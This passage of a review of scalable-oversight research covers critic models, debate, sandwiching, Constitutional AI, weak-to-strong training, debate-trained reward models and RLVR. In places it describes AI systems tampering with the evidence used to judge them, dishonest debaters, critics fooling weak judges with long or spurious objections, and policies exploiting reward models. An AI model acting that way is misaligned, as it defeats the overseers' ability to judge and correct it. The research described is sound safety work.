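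The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. But it had helped people find errors that ordinary raters had missed in data OpenAI collected for real RLHF.

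McAleese and colleagues conclude that language models have passed the point where typical people can consistently evaluate them without help, but they also write that some people could surely outperform the critic. They attribute the contractors' poor performance to short reviews, unfamiliar programming libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. Using better reviewers would solve part of this problem.

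The researchers didn't test whether the critics' help produces a better model. That would have meant running RLHF twice, with and without critics, which was too expensive. They warn that the help might not improve the model, because a critic could introduce consistent biases, and RLHF would then train the model toward those biases.

### What recursive reward modelling has to guarantee

OpenAI's researchers saw critics as the first step of recursive reward modelling. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, level-two tasks with an assistant trained on level-one tasks, and so on.

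Leike thought level two alone would achieve a lot, and hoped it would cover much of alignment research. At higher levels, it is hard to know when to trust the assistant, because people can't check its work directly. A model might also be better than its overseers at telling which level a task is on, and misbehave on the tasks they can't judge.

This plan needs a different safety argument from the original form of amplification. In the original, the trained model was supposed to get its good qualities by imitating HCH, an endless tree of people consulting people. If such a tree reasons badly, or ends up pursuing something nobody in it wanted, imitating it perfectly doesn't help. Leike's argument depends on whether a motivated person with a capable assistant can catch a similarly capable model that tries to get, say, malicious code past them. Christiano has pointed out that this argument doesn't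 require HCH to be good. Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy is a serious objection to the original argument but a much weaker one to Leike's, which only requires that faults be easier to find than to hide.

The CriticGPT study gives some evidence about that contest. The contractors who inserted bugs were asked to check that a critic missed each one at least some of the time, so they were trying to beat it. But the evidence is limited, because they were people hiding bugs in short programs rather than a model trained to hide them in a large one.

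The two approaches also tend to use different evidence. An overseer can judge a proposed action before it is taken, which is closer to Christiano's preference, or let the system act and judge the result. With a transit plan, for example, the overseer could read the proposal or watch the trains run. If the model understands the consequences of an action better than its overseer does, judging the proposal wastes that knowledge, so the system may be less competitive. Judging results uses the knowledge, but it gives a dangerous model a reason to tamper with the cameras and passenger counts. Christiano didn't think either problem was severe for the models of 2023, but he expected the risk from judging results to become large eventually.

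### Non-experts with a chatbot

A critic can help a programmer review code, but amplification also has to help people who lack the relevant knowledge. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested testing this by "sandwiching" a model between people who know less than it does and experts who know more. The first group tries to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts check the results at the end.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic, using published answers instead of experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. They could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes.

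| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Some participants came up with a kind of decomposition on their own. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking the whole question, or tested each of the four options as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation.

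Each task started with five participants, but the results cover only four because the researchers excluded the one who outscored the model when working alone. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't.

People working with a model can score higher than either would alone, even if they are bad at oversight. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of 55%. If instead of guessing they copy a model that is right 66% of the time, they will score about 80% without catching any mistakes in the answers they copy.

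*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in Anthropic's data. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern doesn't suggest that the help came from cross-examining the model. As models learn more, people will have fewer answers of their own to add.

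In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions outside their expertise, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers before chatting with the model gave no overall advantage, though it helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

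### Debates about a hidden text

By 2024 language models could argue well enough to test debate properly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotes appeared in it. For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time.

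| Judges' accuracy | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers estimated that people who could read the stories would have scored at least 89%, so the human judges did nearly as well without the text.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the one most likely to win. This made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. That result is the most important one for training, because a policy trained on a judge's verdicts will become more persuasive even if nobody intends it. To the researchers' surprise, letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy.

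Khan and colleagues point out that if the quotes could not be verified, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate works when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the judge couldn't see a text the debaters could, debate usually beat having the judge answer alone, but giving the judge the text worked better still. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped the weaker judges slightly or not at all. On these questions, a judge as capable as the debaters did worse after a debate than it did alone.

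Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving judges evidence they didn't have. By contrast, someone reviewing a transit plan can usually read the whole plan, but needs help seeing what is wrong with it.

Kenton and colleagues found a clearer advantage for debate when a model could choose which answer to defend. Judges who heard only a single consultant were about equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more wrong answers, but also rejected some right ones.

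*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles to find out when a critic helps a judge that can see all the information. Criticism improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs and had no effect for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. This rule is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

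Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique, and further replies added nothing. In theory, long exchanges let a weak judge settle very hard questions. But these models had never been trained to debate, so they may not have been able to use the extra turns well.

### Constitutional AI

The experiments so far kept the judge separate from the model being judged, and mostly didn't train on the verdicts. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did train on them in December 2022, and removed the human judge from part of the process. Their method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to avoid harmful responses using a short list of written principles:

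1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. It criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it. The model then trains to imitate the rewritten answers.
2. The new model writes pairs of responses, and an AI picks the one that fits a principle better. A reward model learns from these picks, together with human judgements of helpfulness, and the policy trains against it as in RLHF.

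The second stage gave rise to the name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", or RLAIF.

There is a good case for calling Constitutional AI a form of amplification. A model that answers, criticises and rewrites does better than the same model answering once, which makes this the amplification step. Training the model to produce the improved answer in a single call is the distillation step. People still set the standard by writing the principles, but a model applies them, much as $H'$ stood in for the human expert in 2018. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, counts Constitutional AI among the ways of using AI to strengthen human oversight.

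But it can also be seen as a cheaper way to get the judgements that raters would have given. Most people can tell whether a response helps someone to hurt a neighbour. Having an AI make thousands of such judgements saves money and spares people from reading unpleasant material, which is scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, but it doesn't make people better at judging responses. McAleese and colleagues accordingly classify the method as self-correction, which improves a model's answers, and reserve "scalable oversight" for methods that help humans judge those answers better.

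The second description fits what Anthropic tested in 2022. Constitutional AI applied amplification's method to a problem that RLHF could already handle at greater cost. The same method could be applied to harder tasks, but the AI's judgments would then have to be better than a person's, and the experiment gave no evidence that they would be.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Another approach, weak-to-strong supervision, leaves the overseer as weak as before. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one.

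In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea that a large model may already have a good concept of, for instance, whether a program works, and that labels that are right most of the time might be enough to direct it to that concept. The model could then ignore the supervisor's mistakes instead of learning them. InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages its raters had hardly covered, which was an earlier hint that training can carry over like this.

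They tested it with a small model in the human's place, and measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 80% when trained on true labels and 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, then training on the weak labels has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. GPT-4, supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2, reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. This required an extra term in the loss that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot response people prefer, which is the job of a reward model in RLHF.

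If this worked reliably, amplification could be unnecessary even if the evaluation-limit claim were true. The method depends on networks generalising in the right direction, though it needs no decomposition. A model could instead learn to report what its overseers would believe, as in the vault example. A strong model has read so much human writing that it can probably predict human mistakes quite well, which makes those mistakes easier to learn than the rather arbitrary ones of a small network. The approaches can be combined, since better labels leave less for generalisation to correct.

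### Training on debates

The first strong evidence that an AI helper can improve training itself came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions and stayed unchanged. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

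In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a copy of the model being trained first wrote a critique of the solution. The judge gave eight verdicts, and if six of them favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The model trained as solver and critic at the same time.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse, the pattern that Gao and colleagues had measured in reward models. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solutions stayed near their best. At its peak, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later decline matters more than this small gain of two percentage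 points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

This is closer to amplification's full cycle than anything else since 2018. The current model helped its own overseer, the overseer's improved judgements were used in training, and the helper improved along with the policy. But the overseer was a small AI model, not a person, and it only judged whether a final answer was right, without using the helper to answer subquestions.

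The set-up was also easy to break. In early runs the critic won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques, because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining anything complicated. Kenton and colleagues think training on debates probably produces a critic that fools the judge by default. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues saw solutions improve while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

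When DeepMind's researchers made the judge even weaker, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for this. Extra turns may therefore help more in training than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

### Amplified oversight

DeepMind now calls this area "amplified oversight", a name that Jain and colleagues trace to the double meaning of "scalable oversight".

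Their own experiment tested fact-checking. They built an AI that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotes and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters. When an AI system is already more accurate than people, adding them to it often makes it less accurate.

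The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used how often its answers agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the people the search results and quotes the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

When the AI showed raters its reasoning, verdict and confidence as well as the evidence, they relied on it too much. The best form of assistance in this experiment was therefore to show only the evidence, which limits the AI's chances of persuading a rater to accept its mistakes. Even this stopped helping once the raters had had some practice, and some other kinds of assistance became harmful.

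*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate again, in five experiments with 507 participants who knew little about the subjects they judged. Each participant chose between two statements on a topic such as supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half began with a false belief about the topic.

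Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who heard from a single consultant did no better, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the debates moved a misinformed group from below chance to somewhat above it. This is progress, but it would make a poor training signal on its own. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

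AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The AI judges already knew far more than the human judges, so they had less to learn from debate.

None of these experiments tests what happens over many rounds, when each generation of models oversees the next. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated this in 2025 by treating oversight as a game with Elo ratings for the overseer and the system it oversees. In chess, a gap of 400 points means the stronger player is expected to win ten games for every loss. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time for debate and between 9% and 14% for their three other games, even with a chain of intermediate overseers. Elasky and colleagues note that success rates fell in every game as the overseen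 system grew stronger. Party games and staged debates are a shaky basis for predicting how companies will control advanced AI, but this decline counts against any theory in which help for overseers keeps pace indefinitely with the systems they oversee.

### How much of the cycle came through

| Method | Who judges | Help | Trained back into the model? | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critiquing models | Labellers | Critiques from the same model | No | No |
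| CriticGPT | Contractors | Critiques from a trained critic | Not in the experiment | No |
| Sandwiching | Non-experts | Free conversation with a model | No | No |
| Debates of 2024 | People or AI models | Opposing arguments | No | No |
| Constitutional AI | An AI, for harmlessness | Written principles | Yes | No |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker AI | None | Yes | In a few tests |
| Debate training | A weaker AI | Critiques from the current model | Yes | Yes, with a fixed judge |
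| DeepMind's fact-checking | People and an AI | Search results and quotes | No | No |

The researchers trained models on verdicts from AI judges but not on verdicts from human judges. The reason is mostly practical. Training takes an enormous number of verdicts, and people take longer to reach each one when they read a debate or check a critique than when they just pick a response.

Companies have also used AI to grade responses during training. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes classifiers built from GPT-4 that checked responses against written rules and supplied part of the reward. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists Constitutional AI alongside human feedback. Elasky and colleagues cite reports from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba to show that companies use AI ratings, human experts or both to assign rewards on tasks no program can check. These documents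 show that AI grading is a normal part of training, but not how much of the reward comes from it or how often a person reviews the grades.

Much less is public about AI that helps a human grader. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in 2024, it said it was starting to bring similar models into its labelling work, but it hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without this help.

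## Reasoning models and automatically checked rewards, 2024 to 2026

For some tasks, developers don't need a judge. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it and use the result as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, the first models successfully trained with RLVR were OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The rest of the industry soon made RLVR a priority.

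Lambert gives the example of adding the prime numbers below 20. A program finds the model's final answer and returns a reward of 1 if that answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a function, the program runs tests on the code. Lambert and his co-workers, who coined the name RLVR, first planned to call the method learning from "ground truth". But many different functions can pass the same tests, so there is often no single correct answer to match.

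### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the method in detail. They started with a model that had learned only to predict text, and trained a first version called R1-Zero. Each training step went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A solution consisted of some reasoning and a final answer, and could run to tens of thousands of tokens.
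2. A program scored each solution by comparing its answer with the correct one or running tests on its code. It also rewarded the model for marking where the reasoning ended and the answer began.
3. Training made solutions with above-average scores more likely, and those with below-average scores less likely.

The third step uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It gives solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, an "advantage" of

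$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct, and ignore the reward for format. Each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 fail, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

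RLHF needs a penalty for drift because its reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar responses. A program that compares a numerical answer with the correct one doesn't have this problem, although a weak set of tests can still reward bad code. DeepSeek could therefore train for 10,400 steps with a very weak penalty, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference model used to measure drift with the latest model. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in large training runs.

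During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its solutions also grew much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, without human-written examples of how to do this.

But R1-Zero wasn't very good at writing, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several stages of training, including imitation of readable examples. The last stage combined checked rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, which an earlier DeepSeek model had compared in place of human raters.

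DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead the policy to exploit them. The final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of which responses a judge prefers, from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. RLVR had therefore taken over part of the training process, but preference training was still useful.

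### The resemblance to amplification

Christiano had described a similar pattern in October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A 1,600-step search then looks ahead and finds a better move than the network would have picked without searching. The network trains to predict that move directly, which makes the next search stronger.

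In amplification, a person working with several copies of the model does the job of the search. AlphaZero, which extended DeepMind's method to chess and shogi, follows the same cycle, as does Expert Iteration, which other researchers developed for the board game Hex.

| Method | Source of improvement | Source of correctness | What trains back into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Iteration | Search through possible moves | The rules of the game | The moves the search chose |
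| AlphaZero | Search guided by the network's own predictions | The rules of the game | The chosen moves and who won |
| Iterated amplification (2018) | A person splitting questions among copies of the model | The person's way of splitting questions and combining answers | The final answer |
| RLVR | Many attempts, each with long reasoning | A program that checks answers | Whole solutions, including the reasoning |

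In all four, extra computation produces something better than the model's usual first attempt, and training makes that result easier to reach next time. RLVR mostly reduces the number of attempts needed. If R1-Zero initially solved a problem once in 16 tries, training could make it succeed on most tries, but each try might be longer than before.

Later training can also shorten the reasoning. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Gwern Branwen suggested in early 2025 that every problem o1 solved could become a training example for its successor, with the dead ends removed from the reasoning. The successor would then have better intuitions about what to try. Branwen was guessing at OpenAI's plans, but DeepSeek openly trained several smaller models on the output of its larger ones.

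R1-Zero also provides a simple example of an amplification step without a program to check the answers. When several copies of the model answered each AIME question and the most common answer counted as final, the score rose from 77.9% for one copy to 86.7%. A developer could train the model to give the majority's answer in a single attempt, but shared mistakes and questions with many good answers would cause the same problems as in Christiano's voting scheme.

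### What amplification does without

The resemblance stops at the source of correctness. Amplification has no external objective, which Christiano and colleagues called the key difference from Expert Iteration.

Amplification is harder to keep stable than AlphaGo Zero's training. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post about AlphaGo Zero, pointed out that someone eventually wins a game of Go, even if both sides play badly, so the result can correct the network's estimates of who is ahead. A model that answers subquestions from copies of itself gets no such correction, and may settle on answers that agree with one another but are wrong. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

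Those experiments showed that training could be stable without an external reward, at least on toy problems where a program stood in for the person. RLVR can't extend that result to real tasks because it always uses an external reward. Its success is good evidence that a language model can learn from the best of its own long attempts at a problem, but not that a person can define a goal by deciding how to split up a question. For a transit plan, no program can check whether a new line is worth the disruption it causes.

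Christiano and colleagues also anticipated that, given an external measure of quality, a person wouldn't need to propose a decomposition and an AI could search for whatever worked best. So the theory never predicted that companies would use amplification for competition mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically.

### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, who had discussed amplification with Christiano for years, saw the reliance on RLVR as a possible warning. Language models have learned from a huge share of all human writing. If they could reason well enough, companies might be able to make them much more capable through repeated amplification, without a checker. Instead, companies seemed to be getting most of their gains from RLVR.

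Dai asked whether this impression was right and, if so, why. The cause might be a flaw in language models, which better models could fix. It might instead be a flaw in human reasoning, in which case even HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting people, would never have worked. Or perhaps no reasoner can become arbitrarily capable just by consulting itself.

One reply was that language models have a fixable weakness but HCH has a deeper problem, because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. A tree of forecasters can't work out next month's weather from measurements that nobody took. Even when reasoning could settle a question, it is often much easier to go and look. Christiano's worry about inaccessible information was similar. The reply is a good argument against unlimited amplification from a fixed stock of knowledge, but the basic idea also allows a person directing copies of a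 model to ask them to run a survey or an experiment.

Another reply was that RLVR already contains part of amplification, since the model takes a long time to work something out and then trains to do it faster. Someone objected that this depends on good hunches about which approaches to try. Mathematics and programming have a huge supply of checkable examples that can teach a model these hunches, but other fields may not. Others thought the problem was that language models lack something people have, such as the ability to keep learning while thinking a question through.

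Companies might not have used amplification even if it worked. For tasks with a checker, the 2018 paper gives a simpler explanation than failure, which is that they didn't need it. For other tasks, no company has published a large test of the full method, so its absence could equally reflect cost, lack of interest or failure. RLVR has made it harder for amplification to compete, because an amplified system would now have to keep up with models trained on an enormous number of checked problems.

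### New abilities or better odds?

If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, it may be a poor engine for amplification, which has to keep reaching harder problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is

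$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Pass@256 therefore gives a rough idea of which problems a model can solve at all.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems and tested it on new ones:

| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved in 256 tries |
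|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RLVR nearly tripled the success rate on a single try but reduced the range of problems the model could solve. In another comparison, on 30 AIME problems, the original model solved 23 when it had many tries, while the RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original model's success. Researchers read its solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it solved on an easier test, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning.

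They also found that imitating a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Amplification's distillation step also imitates a stronger system, but that system consists of a person and copies of the model itself. The benefit therefore depends on whether the person and the copies can together solve problems that the model alone wouldn't solve in hundreds of tries.

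*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the decline in pass@256 is partly a result of how developers usually run RLVR. A model that solves a problem even once in eight tries will almost certainly solve it in 256. More training on that problem can't extend the range of problems the model can solve, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, which can put other problems out of reach. In the paper's tests, some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number became unsolvable, which hid the gain.

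They then trained mostly on problems the model hadn't yet solved, discouraging its failed attempts. On the 2025 AIME, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On two larger tests, the new method kept the range of problems the model could solve roughly the same, while ordinary RLVR had reduced it.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) supplemented RLVR with worked solutions from a teacher. Under ordinary GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, so it learns least from hard problems. In each of three rounds, the researchers picked 20 problems near or just beyond the edge of a model's ability, trained it to imitate the teacher's solutions, and then returned to RLVR. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average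 of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas behind this gain may have come from the teacher.

Researchers have also looked for changes inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly active by the end, and presents them as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), however, finds that in arithmetic RLVR changed which outputs the model produced without reshaping how it represented its reasoning errors. These results are compatible, since training could build a few new features while leaving others unchanged.

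Much of this evidence comes from small models. Chen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion, and the largest model in Yue and colleagues' main mathematics tests had 32 billion. The model behind R1 has 671 billion. Lambert mentions signs that RLVR for reasoning only became practical with leading models from about 2024, so results from small models may not apply to larger ones. Lambert's *Lecture 5* still lists the question of new abilities as open.

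These experiments suggest that ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, and that it can also teach the model to solve new ones when training concentrates on the right problems. Even the first effect can be very valuable. A long proof may require a hundred correct steps in a row, and raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99.9% takes it from almost never finishing such a proof to usually finishing it.

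### Proofs that a computer can check

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, and the proof-checking program Lean verified many of the proofs. Lean reads mathematics written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted, no matter how convincing the argument looks to a person.

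This avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found in debate. Lean would require Alice to give a complete proof that 8,051 is prime, and she couldn't supply one. But a person or an AI has to write out every step in a form Lean can read.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If a definition is slightly wrong, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different, much easier theorem. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and an expert can judge it without following the proof. People can therefore rely on a proof that none of them has understood, without an amplified judge to explain it.

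That is a success for oversight of work that is very hard for people to produce. It shows that a task can become extremely difficult without becoming hard to verify, so difficulty alone doesn't create a need for amplification. It doesn't refute the evaluation-limit claim, because that claim is about unaided human judgement, and Lean replaces human judgement for the part of the task that people find hardest. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving or whether a mathematical model of a city describes the real one.

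### Tasks without a checker

DeepSeek's researchers were confident that RLVR could surpass people at any task with a good verifier, however hard people found it. They considered tasks without a good verifier, such as writing, an open problem. Even a good verifier may be too slow for training. In early 2025 they had done little RLVR on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate.

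Training on checkable tasks might also improve a model at other tasks, and Lambert writes that the gains carry over to some fields the model hasn't practised. But in R1's development, one stage of reasoning training raised the AIME score from 59% to 74% while doing little for general responses. The AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1 to 55.8, and the score on a similar test, Arena-Hard, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. These tests measure which answers a judge prefers, so they don't show whether the model became better at tasks such as planning a railway.

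Developers increasingly use graded rewards for such tasks. In his lecture, Lambert says that training now mixes verifiable rewards with rubrics and other tools, and that RLHF and RLVR are rarely cleanly separated in practice. A rubric is a list of specific things a good response should do. A person or a model writes the list, and a grader, usually another model, checks the response against it. The criteria for a transit plan might be that it includes maintenance costs, explains its passenger forecast and considers noise at night. If the plan meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria, its reward is 0.7.

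Rubric grading resembles amplification in that it breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, and whoever writes the rubric expresses their values by choosing and weighting the criteria. But a rubric is fixed before the grader sees the response. A person using amplification could notice an odd passenger forecast in the plan, ask a copy of the model to investigate it, and then ask about whatever the copy found. A grader with a fixed list may only confirm that the plan contains a forecast.

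A rubric also makes a vague question look more like a test, but it does not make the grader more reliable. The policy can learn to satisfy the wording of each criterion, or to write explanations that the grader wrongly accepts. DeepSeek limited preference rewards to 400 steps, which shows that such exploitation was a practical concern in 2025. DeepMind's debate training kept a model judge reliable for longer, but this was on mathematics problems, where the researchers could compare its verdicts with known answers.

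## What commercial success can and cannot confirm

Hundreds of millions of people now use products that rely on RLHF, which started partly as a step toward amplification. People can easily count this wide use as evidence for the whole plan. *Do the Successes of Technology Evidence the Truth of Theories?* (1995), a philosophy paper, describes more generally how people take a technology's continued success as confirmation of the theory behind it.

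A product's success is sometimes evidence for a theory. A radio works only if electromagnetic theory is roughly correct about how signals travel, so every working radio is some evidence for that theory. ChatGPT doesn't depend on iterated amplification in this way.

### Working parts and idle parts

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which parts of a successful theory explain its success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes Philip Kitcher's distinction between "working posits", which a theory needs to succeed, and "idle parts", which it could do without.

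RLHF works only if people's comparisons contain enough information, a network can learn to predict them at an affordable cost, and a policy improves when it trains on those predictions. InstructGPT didn't use iterated amplification's trees of helpers, because its contractors judged responses without help.

The usual objection to this distinction is that people can draw it after the fact, by declaring that the working parts were whichever ones turned out to be true. With a product, one can leave a part out and see whether the product still works. OpenAI left out the helpers, though not as a test, and InstructGPT worked, so its success can't be due to them. Its success also doesn't show that helpers are useless, because contractors mostly skipped the tasks they would have needed a helper for.

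Amplification helped motivate the people who built RLHF, but a theory can do that without being true. People who start from a false theory may still build something useful, even if it isn't what they set out to build.

### A worked example

Let $A$ be the cheap-feedback assumption, and let $B$ be everything else the amplification program needs. Suppose that in 2016 someone gives $A$ a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is, $B$ has a 40% chance. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The chance that the whole program is sound is then

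$$P(A \text{ and } B) = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$$

Now suppose the RLHF experiments establish $A$ beyond doubt:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = 1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$$

The program's chance of being sound has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the chance of $B$ is still 40%. The whole gain comes from ruling out one way the program could have failed. That deserves some credit, because the experiments could have shown that human feedback was hopelessly expensive, which would have reduced the program's chance to zero.

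In *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) analyse the general problem that evidence for one claim can also raise the probability of that claim combined with an unrelated one. For example, a dinosaur bone in a quarry makes it more likely that dinosaurs lived there. It also makes it more likely that both dinosaurs lived there and it will rain next Tuesday, even though the bone has nothing to do with the weather.

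They show how large the second effect is. If $A$ is true and the evidence is equally likely whether or not $B$ is, then

$$\text{gain for } (A \text{ and } B) = P(B \mid A) \times \text{gain for } A$$

In the example, $A$ gains 0.5, so the whole program gains $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. It gains less than $A$, the part that the evidence supports, unless $B$ was already certain.

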